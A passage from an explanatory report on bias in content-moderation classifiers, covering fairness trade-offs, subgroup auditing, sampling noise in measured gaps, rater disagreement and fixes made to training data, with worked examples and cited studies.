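| 99% | 1% | 20 (0.25%) | 10 (0.05%) | 0.2 points | 4.75 |

The ratio stays the same because it depends only on the base rates. But the number of wrongly flagged comments about the group falls from 350 to 20, which matters far more than the ratio to the people who wrote them. The criteria still conflict, but hardly anyone would notice. A developer who wants to reduce the harm is therefore usually better off improving the model than choosing between criteria, as long as the model gets better at classifying comments about the group. If it improves only on other comments, the gap will grow.

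Current classifiers are still a long way from the bottom row, as the Bluesky test showed.

Improving the model also cannot overcome the limits of its input. In Kleinberg and colleagues' definition, perfect prediction requires that all items with the same observable features have the same correct label. A classifier that receives only the text of a comment cannot meet that condition when the same words are a joke in one thread and an attack in another. More context, such as the rest of the conversation, can separate some of these cases, but it cannot help where raters given the same context still disagree about the label.

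## Why no set of tests can certify a classifier as unbiased

Even if a developer accepts that fairness criteria involve trade-offs and trains a classifier that meets all the criteria that matter most, they can't certify it as unbiased. The tests may omit a criterion or a group that matters, chance affects the results, and people's language changes after the tests.

Many researchers don't test their classifiers for bias. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate-speech detection, only 35.7% of which fully reported a fairness or bias analysis.

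### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that when two groups' data differ, no finite set of fairness criteria that compare the groups' averages can certify a classifier as fair. A group's false positive rate is one such average, taken over its harmless comments, with each comment the classifier flags counted as 1 and each of the others as 0.

The proof is geometric. It represents each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, constructed so that different distributions always land on different points. Let δ be the arrow from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion is a direction v in the same space, and the groups satisfy it when δ is at a right angle to v, written ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the groups satisfy all m criteria on a list, δ is at a right angle to every one of them, but its length is still not zero because the groups differ. The direction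 of δ itself is therefore another criterion, and the groups violate it:

⟨δ/‖δ‖, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0

Adding this criterion to the list doesn't help, because other groups can satisfy the longer list and still differ. In an invented example, the only criterion is equal false positive rates at a threshold of 0.7.

| Score of harmless comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 25% | 45% |
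| Above 0.7 | 5% | 5% |

Suppose a classifier passes a test because two groups both have a false positive rate of 5%. At a threshold of 0.4, their rates would be 30% and 50%. The developer could add that threshold to the checklist, but the scores could still differ within one of the bands. In general, dividing the scores into m + 2 bands gives m + 2 unknown shares, while m criteria and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% give only m + 1 equations. There is therefore always room for a difference that the checklist misses. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

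The theorem has less practical force than its slogan suggests. It shows that a finite checklist cannot certify that two groups' data are identical, but no platform needs them to be. Comments about Muslims presumably mention mosques more often than comments about Christians do. The data would therefore fail a test that compared how often the word appears, but this difference would harm nobody. *The Pokémon Theorem* acknowledges that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

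The theorem also doesn't prevent a platform from checking a specific property. A quantity with d possible values needs only d − 1 suitable criteria, and a decision to flag or not has two values. For two known groups and one threshold, comparing the false positive rates and the miss rates covers everything equalized odds requires. Well-chosen criteria also shrink the worst difference that can remain. On the COMPAS data, the best two criteria left a difference too small to measure, although they were the directions in which the data varied most, not standard fairness criteria. The theorem doesn't cover individual or causal notions of fairness, so it doesn't apply to word-swap tests.

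### Groups within groups

In practice, a classifier can also treat two broad groups equally while treating the smaller groups inside them very differently. The invented figures below show wrong flags per 1,000 harmless comments, with the same number of comments in each of the four inner cells.

| | About women | About men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Muslims | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| About Christians | 20 | 80 | 50 |
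| All | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A classifier can show no gap in audits by religion and by gender, yet be four times as likely to flag a harmless comment about Muslim women as one about Muslim men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The bias needn't be deliberate, and they report that standard training methods produced similar fairness violations on real data.

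The number of intersections that would also need testing grows quickly with the number of protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues note that d protected attributes define 2^d groups. They cite Facebook's hate-speech policy of the time, which listed eight attributes and protected any combination of them. That makes 256 groups even if each attribute counts only as present or absent.

Even a large test set can have too few comments to check every combination of identities for bias. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses a version of Civil Comments with 447,998 comments, of which 30%, or about 134,000, are for testing. The dataset has eight identity groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. These form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. If each identity appeared in 3% of comments, independently of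 the others, the test set would have about 4,000 comments for each identity, 120 for each pair and fewer than four for each set of three. Real mentions are not independent, so some combinations would have more comments and others fewer.

Even 120 comments are too few to measure a miss rate well. If 20% of them are toxic, the miss rate is calculated from only 24 comments. If the classifier misses eight of these, the measured rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 53%.

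Testing every possible subset is not the answer either. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the test to subgroups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, and they discount small ones. For false positives, their condition is

(share of all items that are harmless and in the subgroup) × (gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

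where γ is the tolerance. With γ at 0.005, a subgroup whose harmless comments make up 1% of all comments could have a false positive rate 50 points above the overall rate. At 0.1%, the classifier could flag every one of its harmless comments and still pass. Kearns and colleagues need this discount because rates for tiny groups are too noisy to estimate. It also means that the guarantee is weakest for the smallest minorities.

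They also prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. This matters when there are too many subgroups to list, though ordinary learning methods often find violations anyway. They use these methods to train a classifier through a game between two algorithms. The learner proposes a classifier, the auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner is penalized for that subgroup in the next round.

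Kearns and colleagues tried the method on data about crime in 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes related to race. Depending on the tolerance, the resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation. Always predicting low crime would have given 30% error. The experiment shows that subgroup fairness can be compatible with useful predictions, but with considerably lower accuracy. They measured both error and fairness on the training data, so the results might not hold for new cases.

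A related approach, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups can achieve this for any collection of groups, as long as each group is large.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a version of multicalibration that Meta runs in hundreds of production models. They argue that companies had made little use of earlier methods because engineers had to define every group by hand, and because the methods scaled poorly and could make predictions worse. With MCGrad, engineers choose only the features to protect, such as age and country. The algorithm then uses decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the model is miscalibrated, for example posts from one country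 that score around 0.4 when 60% of them are harmful. It corrects those scores and searches again, since a correction can upset calibration elsewhere. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data.

In live tests of 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24. This is strong evidence that multi-group methods work at scale, but the result concerns overall performance, not the error left in any identity group. Someone still has to choose the features, and the trees can't split on a trait the data don't record. Even calibration in every group does not equalize error rates when base rates differ.

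### Gaps that appear by chance

Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that, by chance, the classifier will appear to serve one of them badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports simulated tests of a classifier with a true error rate of exactly 10% in every language variety. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates measured across the varieties.

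| Varieties compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

An auditor who tests ten varieties with 100 cases each should expect a gap of 9.2 points even if the classifier serves everyone equally. With 400 cases each, the expected gap is still 4.6 points.

A short calculation gives the same figures. The standard error of a 10% rate measured on 100 cases is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are on average about 3.1 standard errors apart, or just over 9 points. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error and therefore the gap. All three authors are affiliated with Tuteliq, a company that sells harm-detection systems, but their affiliation matters little here because anyone can check the arithmetic.

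Auditors often use a bootstrap to estimate the margin of error. They repeatedly resample the test results with replacement, recalculate the gap each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps. This method fails for the gap between the best-served and worst-served varieties. That gap can never be negative, so the resampled values cannot spread evenly around a true gap of zero. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten equally served varieties, the interval never contained zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

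Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, identify another cause and offer a correction. They replace the gap with the variance of error rates across groups, for which they can calculate the effect of chance:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the ten-variety example with 100 cases each, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009. The measured variance will therefore average 0.0009 even though the true variance is zero, and subtracting 0.0009 removes the bias. A bootstrap needs a larger correction because it resamples data that already contain noise, which adds a second layer. For a group with error rate p and n cases, Lum and colleagues subtract

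2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

which is nearly twice as much. They tested this on 100 simulated groups with identical true performance and 50 cases each. The ordinary bootstrap interval never contained the true variance, while the double-corrected one contained it 99.7% of the time. When true performance differed between the groups, the figures were 15.4% and 94.9%.

The correction can change a conclusion. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the model's true positive rate appeared to differ by race and by age under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. That does not prove that the model treats the groups equally. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test set, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Lum and colleagues also warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee a fair system.

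Sabadin and colleagues suggest a check that still uses the best-to-worst gap. The auditor shuffles the test outcomes among the varieties many times, calculates the gap after each shuffle, and reports how far the real gap exceeds the average shuffled one. They also estimate how many cases a test needs. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate of 20%, and about 800 give the same chance of detecting one with a rate of 15%.

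Those numbers apply to each comparison separately. A test of ten languages that measures both kinds of error for five types of harm has 100 cells, so at 800 cases per cell it needs 80,000 labelled cases. It needs more if many cases are variations on one sentence template, because a classifier tends to get such cases right or wrong together. In one part of Sabadin and colleagues' eleven-language test, each language had only about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent cases.

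### Unknown authors

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which group each post belongs to. When a test compares groups of authors, the auditor usually has to guess, because platforms seldom know their users' race, religion or sexuality.

Researchers often use dialect as a proxy for an author's race. They estimate from a post's wording how likely it is to be in African-American English, then compare error rates between posts with high and low probabilities. This is a useful measure of how the classifier treats the dialect, but many Black authors write in other varieties of English, and some users of the dialect are not Black.

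A proxy can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts by Black authors and 4% of those by other authors, a true gap of 4 points. Suppose also that Black authors wrote 70% of the posts a proxy assigns to them and 10% of the posts it assigns to others. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured rates are 6.8% and 4.4%, a gap of only 2.4 points.

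Now suppose the classifier reacts to the dialect itself. It flags 12% of Black authors' posts in dialect and 4% of their other posts, and half of their posts are in dialect, so the overall rate is still 8%. A proxy that selects exactly the dialect posts would then show a gap of 8 points, twice the true gap between Black authors and others. The auditor can't tell which situation applies without knowing who wrote at least some of the posts.

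*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that estimates that weight each person by the probability of belonging to a group are biased when those probabilities are not perfectly accurate. It derives a formula for the bias in measures such as false positive rates and miss rates, but the formula depends on two unknown quantities. An auditor can try plausible values for both and report the resulting range of gaps. This is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the range is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

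### Language that changes after the test

People invent coded insults, reclaim old slurs and find new targets, so a test also goes out of date. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on earlier Civil Comments data and tested it on comments from 2017. The share of comments attacking someone's identity was 3.3 percentage points higher in the later data. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points, to 7.7% of all comments. A general measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below the 0.30 needed to trigger an alarm.

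Xin and colleagues conclude that general measures of change can miss shifts in harm. But their alarm threshold may have been too high, since the alarm also did not go off when they moved the classifier to an entirely different dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech, where the measure reached 0.28. The experiment shows that performance can decline over time, but it does not show that a gap between identity groups widens, because it did not compare misses between them.

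Training the classifier on 800 recent examples chosen for their risk of error raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. It's less clear whether choosing the examples this way helped. An update on random examples reportedly caught a smaller share of the toxic comments but also missed fewer of them, and both can't be true of the same test set.

When a classifier is updated, its old test results describe a model no longer in use. If the test is public, its examples may end up in the new model's training data, which would make the model do better on the test than on live posts. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test sets out of training data and refreshing them on a schedule.

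### What a test can establish

A test can put a limit on one particular gap. Suppose an auditor randomly draws 800 harmless posts in each of two dialects from a platform's March traffic. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 80 posts in the first dialect and 64 in the second. The measured gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8.

The auditor can then report that in March, at that threshold and by the labels used, the false positive rate for the first dialect was probably no more than 5 points above the rate for the second. A regulator or customer can use that statement and ask for a tighter one, but narrowing the interval to one point either side would take more than 6,000 harmless posts per dialect. The 5-point limit does not apply to missed abuse, other dialects or a threshold of 0.6, and the auditor has to test again once the platform retrains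 the model.

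## Studies of human judgement: disagreement about what is harmful

Every error rate in the previous sections depends on labels, and people who label the same comment often disagree. Developers usually settle the disagreement by a vote when they build the training data. That vote can favour some groups before anyone has trained a classifier.

### How a vote becomes the truth

According to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer usually pays several people to label each text, takes the majority label or the average, and trains the classifier to predict it. In the dataset the paper uses, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 social-media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters per comment. If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

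A majority vote among raters can hide a group's view almost completely. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of everyone else find a certain kind of comment toxic. The table shows how often at least three of five randomly chosen raters would call it toxic.

| Group's share of the raters | Chance that one rater says "toxic" | Chance that the majority says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 29% | 15% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
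| 100% | 90% | 99% |

If 13% of raters came from the group, a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would leave online 85% of the comments that nine in ten members of the group find toxic. Measured against those labels, it would have no false positives or misses for anyone, so it would fall under the fairness theorem's exception for perfect prediction. No test using the same labels could detect the problem. Over-flagging can arise in the same way if most raters mistake a friendly greeting in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult.

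Training on every individual rating instead of on the result of a vote doesn't help much, because a model that gives one score per comment makes the fewest errors by staying close to the largest group's view. Gordon and colleagues trained a standard model on their dataset and compared its predictions with individual raters' scores. On the five-point scale, it was off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian raters, 0.87 for white raters and 1.12 for Black raters.

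### What raters assume and believe

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced a dialect gap in hate speech detection to the labels in the data. They estimated how likely each tweet in two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, was to be in African-American English. Crowd workers had more often labelled tweets "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35) when that likelihood was higher.

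Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller set wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African-American English tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible only because raters had labelled at least seven in eight of those tweets offensive, so there were few inoffensive ones to misclassify.

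These correlations alone can't show that the labels are unfair, since the tweets might differ in how offensive they are. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only the instructions. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers and collected five ratings per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African-American English.

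| Information given to raters | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Sabadin and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation and not in the text. But the experiment doesn't establish which labels are right. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even with the information about race, nearly a third of answers were "yes".

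*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two further studies, which found that raters' beliefs also affect their judgements. In the first, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five contained ordinary swearing, five were in African-American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including an established scale of racist beliefs. Those who scored higher on that scale tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the offensiveness of those posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants at 3.59.

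Participants with stronger racist beliefs rated the posts in African-American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Black and white participants did not differ measurably in how offensive they found these posts. The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 173 participants, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Participants with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts more leniently, though the link was weaker. Conservative participants rated posts in African-American English as both more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did.

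If these results hold generally, recruiting more Black raters would do less to correct the labels on posts written in dialect than a developer might hope. Recruiting raters by their beliefs would change the labels on anti-Black posts more, but the developer's choice of beliefs would then determine those labels.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of participants who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this analysis as a pilot.

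### Simulated moderator pools

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues to estimate how much disagreement among raters changes what users see. After dropping incomplete records and non-binary respondents, who were too few to simulate, they had 501,540 judgements by 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity and said whether it should be allowed, should be removed, or "depends on the context". Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed", 15.4% of the answers, as a vote for removal.

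The first analysis compared people who had judged the same comment, holding age, education and politics constant. On comments that divided respondents, women chose removal 33% of the time and men 30%. The figure was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for others. Asian (39%), Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) respondents chose removal more often than white respondents. It is uncertain whether Asian or Black respondents chose it more often, because the underlying regression gives Black respondents the larger coefficient.

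Perception alone does not explain these differences. Women rated the comments as very slightly less toxic than men did, but wanted more of them removed.

The simulation then worked as follows:

1. Choose a make-up for the moderator pool, such as 90% men, and draw 20 respondents to match it. Weight the draw so that their other traits stay close to those of a reference population.
2. Collect every comment that at least one of the 20 had rated.
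3. For each comment, randomly pick one of the team members who had rated it, and remove the comment if that person had said it should go.
4. For each group of users, average the toxicity ratings that members of the group had given, first for all the collected comments and then for those left up.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times with new teams and average the results.

The outcome is the percentage by which moderation lowers the toxicity a group perceives:

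toxicity reduction = (average before − average after) / average before

If women's average rating falls from 1.0 to 0.85, the reduction for women is 15%.

Moderator pools tended to give more protection to users who resembled their members. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the toxicity reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When almost none of the moderators were LGB, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for others. The two reductions were equal only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool.

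Chen and Lee also built four realistic pools. One matched the US population, and another matched published data on Reddit moderators, 76% of whom are men. The other two matched survey respondents with and without experience of moderating. Men got a larger reduction than women under the Reddit pool, 15.0% against 12.1%. Women got the larger reduction under the US population pool, 17.5% against 14.9%. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users got 9.3% to 11.4%, while other users got 14% to 18%.

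In practice several people may judge a comment, so Chen and Lee also tested other rules, such as a majority of five. The dataset has too few ratings per comment for this, so they trained a model to predict how each respondent would have judged comments they had not seen. Under a majority of five, LGB users remained behind until about 70% of the pool was LGB, and Black users remained behind white users until about 60% was Black.

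Chen and Lee conclude that representative pools narrow most gaps but leave Black and LGB users least protected. The finding about Black and LGB users holds under every rule they tried, but the claim about narrowing gaps is less secure. In the version with predicted judgements and one reviewer per comment, the LGB gap was widest under the representative pool, at 6.4 points, and narrowest under the pool with moderating experience, at 3.9 points. The experienced pool was 22% LGB, compared with 6% for the representative pool. A pool that mirrors the population can be worse for a small minority than one that over-represents that minority.

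The size of the in-group effects is also doubtful, because the same person's answers often enter the calculation twice. Only 12% of the comments have a rating from any Hispanic respondent, and fewer than 1% have two. So when a Hispanic team member judges a comment, the "Hispanic" toxicity rating for that comment is nearly always that person's own. In the main simulation, Hispanic users' toxicity reduction drops from 26.6% under the representative pool to about 15% under the Reddit pool and the pool with moderating experience. In the version with predicted judgements, it drops by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Even this smaller drop may be an overestimate, since Chen and Lee adjusted the predictions to match the pattern in the original answers.

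Measuring moderation by the percentage reduction in toxicity can also make it look less effective for groups that give higher ratings. Black respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white respondents did, and LGB respondents rated them about 0.3 points higher than others did. Suppose moderation lowers one group's average rating from 1.0 to 0.82, a reduction of 18%. If another group rates every comment 0.3 points higher, removing the same comments lowers its average from 1.3 to 1.12, a reduction of 14%. This difference of four percentage points is about the size of the gap between Black and white users. The group with higher ratings does see more toxicity after moderation, but its smaller percentage reduction doesn't necessarily mean that moderators overlooked the comments it minds most.

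The simulation measures only under-protection, so a pool that removes more toxic comments looks better even if it also removes harmless posts by the people it is protecting. The respondents were US crowd workers, younger and better educated than the population, who gave personal opinions rather than applying a platform's rules. The dataset also deliberately over-represents comments that people disagree about. The results therefore show that a pool's make-up can shift protection between groups, but not how large the shift is on any real platform.

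### Which raters the models match

Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, measured how well 11 already trained models fit different raters. Eight were classifiers for hate speech or other abuse, and three were general language models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested the models on two datasets that record raters' gender and ethnicity. One has 44,671 messages with about three ratings each, and the other has 1,580 messages with about 27 ratings each.

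The method uses the model's confidence as well as its answer. If a model puts a 70% probability on "hateful", its squared error is 0.09 against a rater who said "hateful" and 0.49 against one who said "not hateful". The method subtracts the error against the majority's label from the error against each rater's label. If most raters said "hateful", a dissenter therefore gets a difference of 0.40, and everyone else gets 0. Urbinati and colleagues then measure how often these differences are positive, negative or zero for white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, and compare each group's pattern with the pattern for all raters together. They treat a large divergence as a sign that the model represents the group's judgements poorly.

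By this measure, the models generally fitted white men best in the larger dataset and non-white men best in the smaller one. By a standard accuracy score, however, the models predicted women's labels better than men's in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that measuring uncertainty reveals bias against non-white people that accuracy misses.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Non-white men had the largest divergence for most models in one dataset and the smallest in the other. Only 4.9% of individual labels in the larger dataset and 9.7% in the smaller one differ from the majority, so the comparison depends on a small share of the labels. A group whose members dissent unusually often will also diverge from the average whatever the model predicts. A developer could use the measure to decide where to look for a problem, but would still need to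 check whether the model or the group's voting pattern caused the divergence.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

One response is to report the disagreement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) suggests training a system to report how many raters would consider a message hate speech. A platform must still decide whether 40%, for example, is enough to delete the message, so the choice moves to whoever sets the threshold. The share is also hard to estimate from so few raters as five. If two of five call a message hateful, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 12% to 77%.

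A share also does not show which raters disagree. A model could predict each demographic group's ratings separately, but members of the same group often disagree. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model only the raters' demographic groups, its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 points. When the model could also learn each rater's habits, the error fell to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from differences between individuals that group membership did not capture.

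Gordon and colleagues propose a method called jury learning, which uses these individual predictions. An operator specifies the traits of 12 jurors, for example six women and six men, evenly split between four racial groups. The system draws 100 juries from the raters who fit the description, predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. Because the jurors don't rate the comment themselves, the verdict depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The operator can also vary the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

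Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors in these designs was 2.9 times the share of non-white raters in the dataset, where 74% of raters were white. The juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's 13.6% of the time, mainly on comments that raters disagreed about.

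A jury makes explicit whose judgements count, but people still disagree, and whoever picks the jurors decides how to resolve the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up. Chen and Lee call the method promising, but their results suggest that it would be hard to satisfy everyone with one jury. Under a majority of five, closing both the Black–white gap and the LGB gap might take a jury that was about 60% Black and 70% LGB, and other users would probably lose some protection.

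Different communities could also follow different rules. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends that labelling instructions draw on a region's hate-speech law and current political climate. Guard models make local rules easier to adopt, since a new policy needs no retraining. A gay forum could allow reclaimed slurs and a school forum could ban them, without the two having to agree. Within each community, however, whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful, and a platform whose posts reach both must still decide which policy applies.

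### How much a written policy can settle

Some of the disagreement in these studies may come from asking people for opinions instead of giving them rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested this by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20, giving each group different instructions, and having everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement appears below as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

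| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but annotators given only a short definition disagreed at least as much as those asked for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that a platform needs labels that follow its policy, so it should not train its classifier on a survey of opinions. Outsiders can also read a written policy and challenge specific parts of it, which they cannot do with an average of anonymous opinions.

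There is also evidence that people disagree less than the most contested examples suggest. In Chen and Lee's data, respondents were unanimous on whether to remove 54,910 of the 102,463 comments, although unanimity is easier to reach when only about five people judge each comment and "depends on the context" counts as a vote to keep it. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusory Interparty Disagreement* that US partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know that they agree.

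A split vote may not reflect a clash of values. Consistent labels also make a classifier easier to train and its errors easier to identify. But a high kappa shows only that raters applied the same rule. Raters following guidelines that classed every reclaimed slur as hateful could agree perfectly and still over-flag people who use those words among themselves. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose which belief the guidelines encode, and that the process can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

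Detailed rules also leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement. According to Sap and colleagues' 2021 paper, raters of both sets of tweets in the 2019 dialect study had detailed definitions, but their labels still varied with dialect. Better guidelines might reduce that effect, such as by explaining the dialect as the 2019 experiment did, but a rater who sees only one tweet would still lack context.

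## Experiments that change the training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so developers can reduce its bias by adding, altering or removing comments in the training data, or by correcting their labels. Better training can reduce both false positives and misses for a group, whereas moving the group's threshold reduces one but increases the other. Researchers have fixed specific faults by changing the data, but the fixes seldom extend far beyond the words and dialects they targeted.

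### Adding harmless examples

Early toxicity models rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the word "gay" appeared mostly in toxic comments in their training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to a training set of 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A model could therefore reduce its training errors by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. The same was not true of "heterosexual", which was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

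Dixon and his co-authors tried to reduce the bias by giving the model more harmless uses of identity terms. They listed 51 terms and picked those that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share for each of these terms into line with the whole dataset. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short, and a model given only long harmless passages might have kept treating "gay" as toxic in short ones. They did not need to label the new passages, because encyclopedia prose is rarely abusive. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless.

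To test the result, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with each identity term, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate and added up the differences. Adding the new passages to the training data reduced this total by 29%. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages increased it by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of text, not the amount. With the new passages, the corresponding total for false negative rates fell by 16%, and the model ranked ordinary comments almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

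That is a good result for a 4% increase in data, but more than two thirds of the unevenness in false positives remained. Part of the reason may be that an encyclopedia article about gay rights doesn't sound much like a man mentioning his husband in an argument. The test was also narrow, using only short artificial sentences that each contained a word from the list.

### Swapping identity words

Garg and colleagues altered existing comments instead of collecting new ones. They trained models on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three methods:

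- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged.
- Counterfactual logit pairing also makes swapped copies, but it penalizes the model during training whenever a comment and its copy get different scores.

The third method minimizes

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary classification error for comment x with label y, and g is the model's score before it becomes a probability. x′ is a swapped copy chosen at random from the possible swaps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Logit pairing changes the training objective as well as the data, but like augmentation, it depends on which copies the developer makes.

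Garg and colleagues trained the models to handle 35 identity terms and held out others to test whether the effect would extend to them. In the table, the score gap is the average change in a harmless comment's score when one identity term replaces another. The last two columns give the average difference in error rates between comments that mention different identities.

| Method | Score gap, trained terms | Score gap, unseen terms | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in miss rates |
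|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 3.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 6.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 points | 11.2 points |

The penalty almost eliminated the score gap for the words it covered and halved the gap in false positive rates. It brought little improvement for unseen words, and the gap in miss rates grew.

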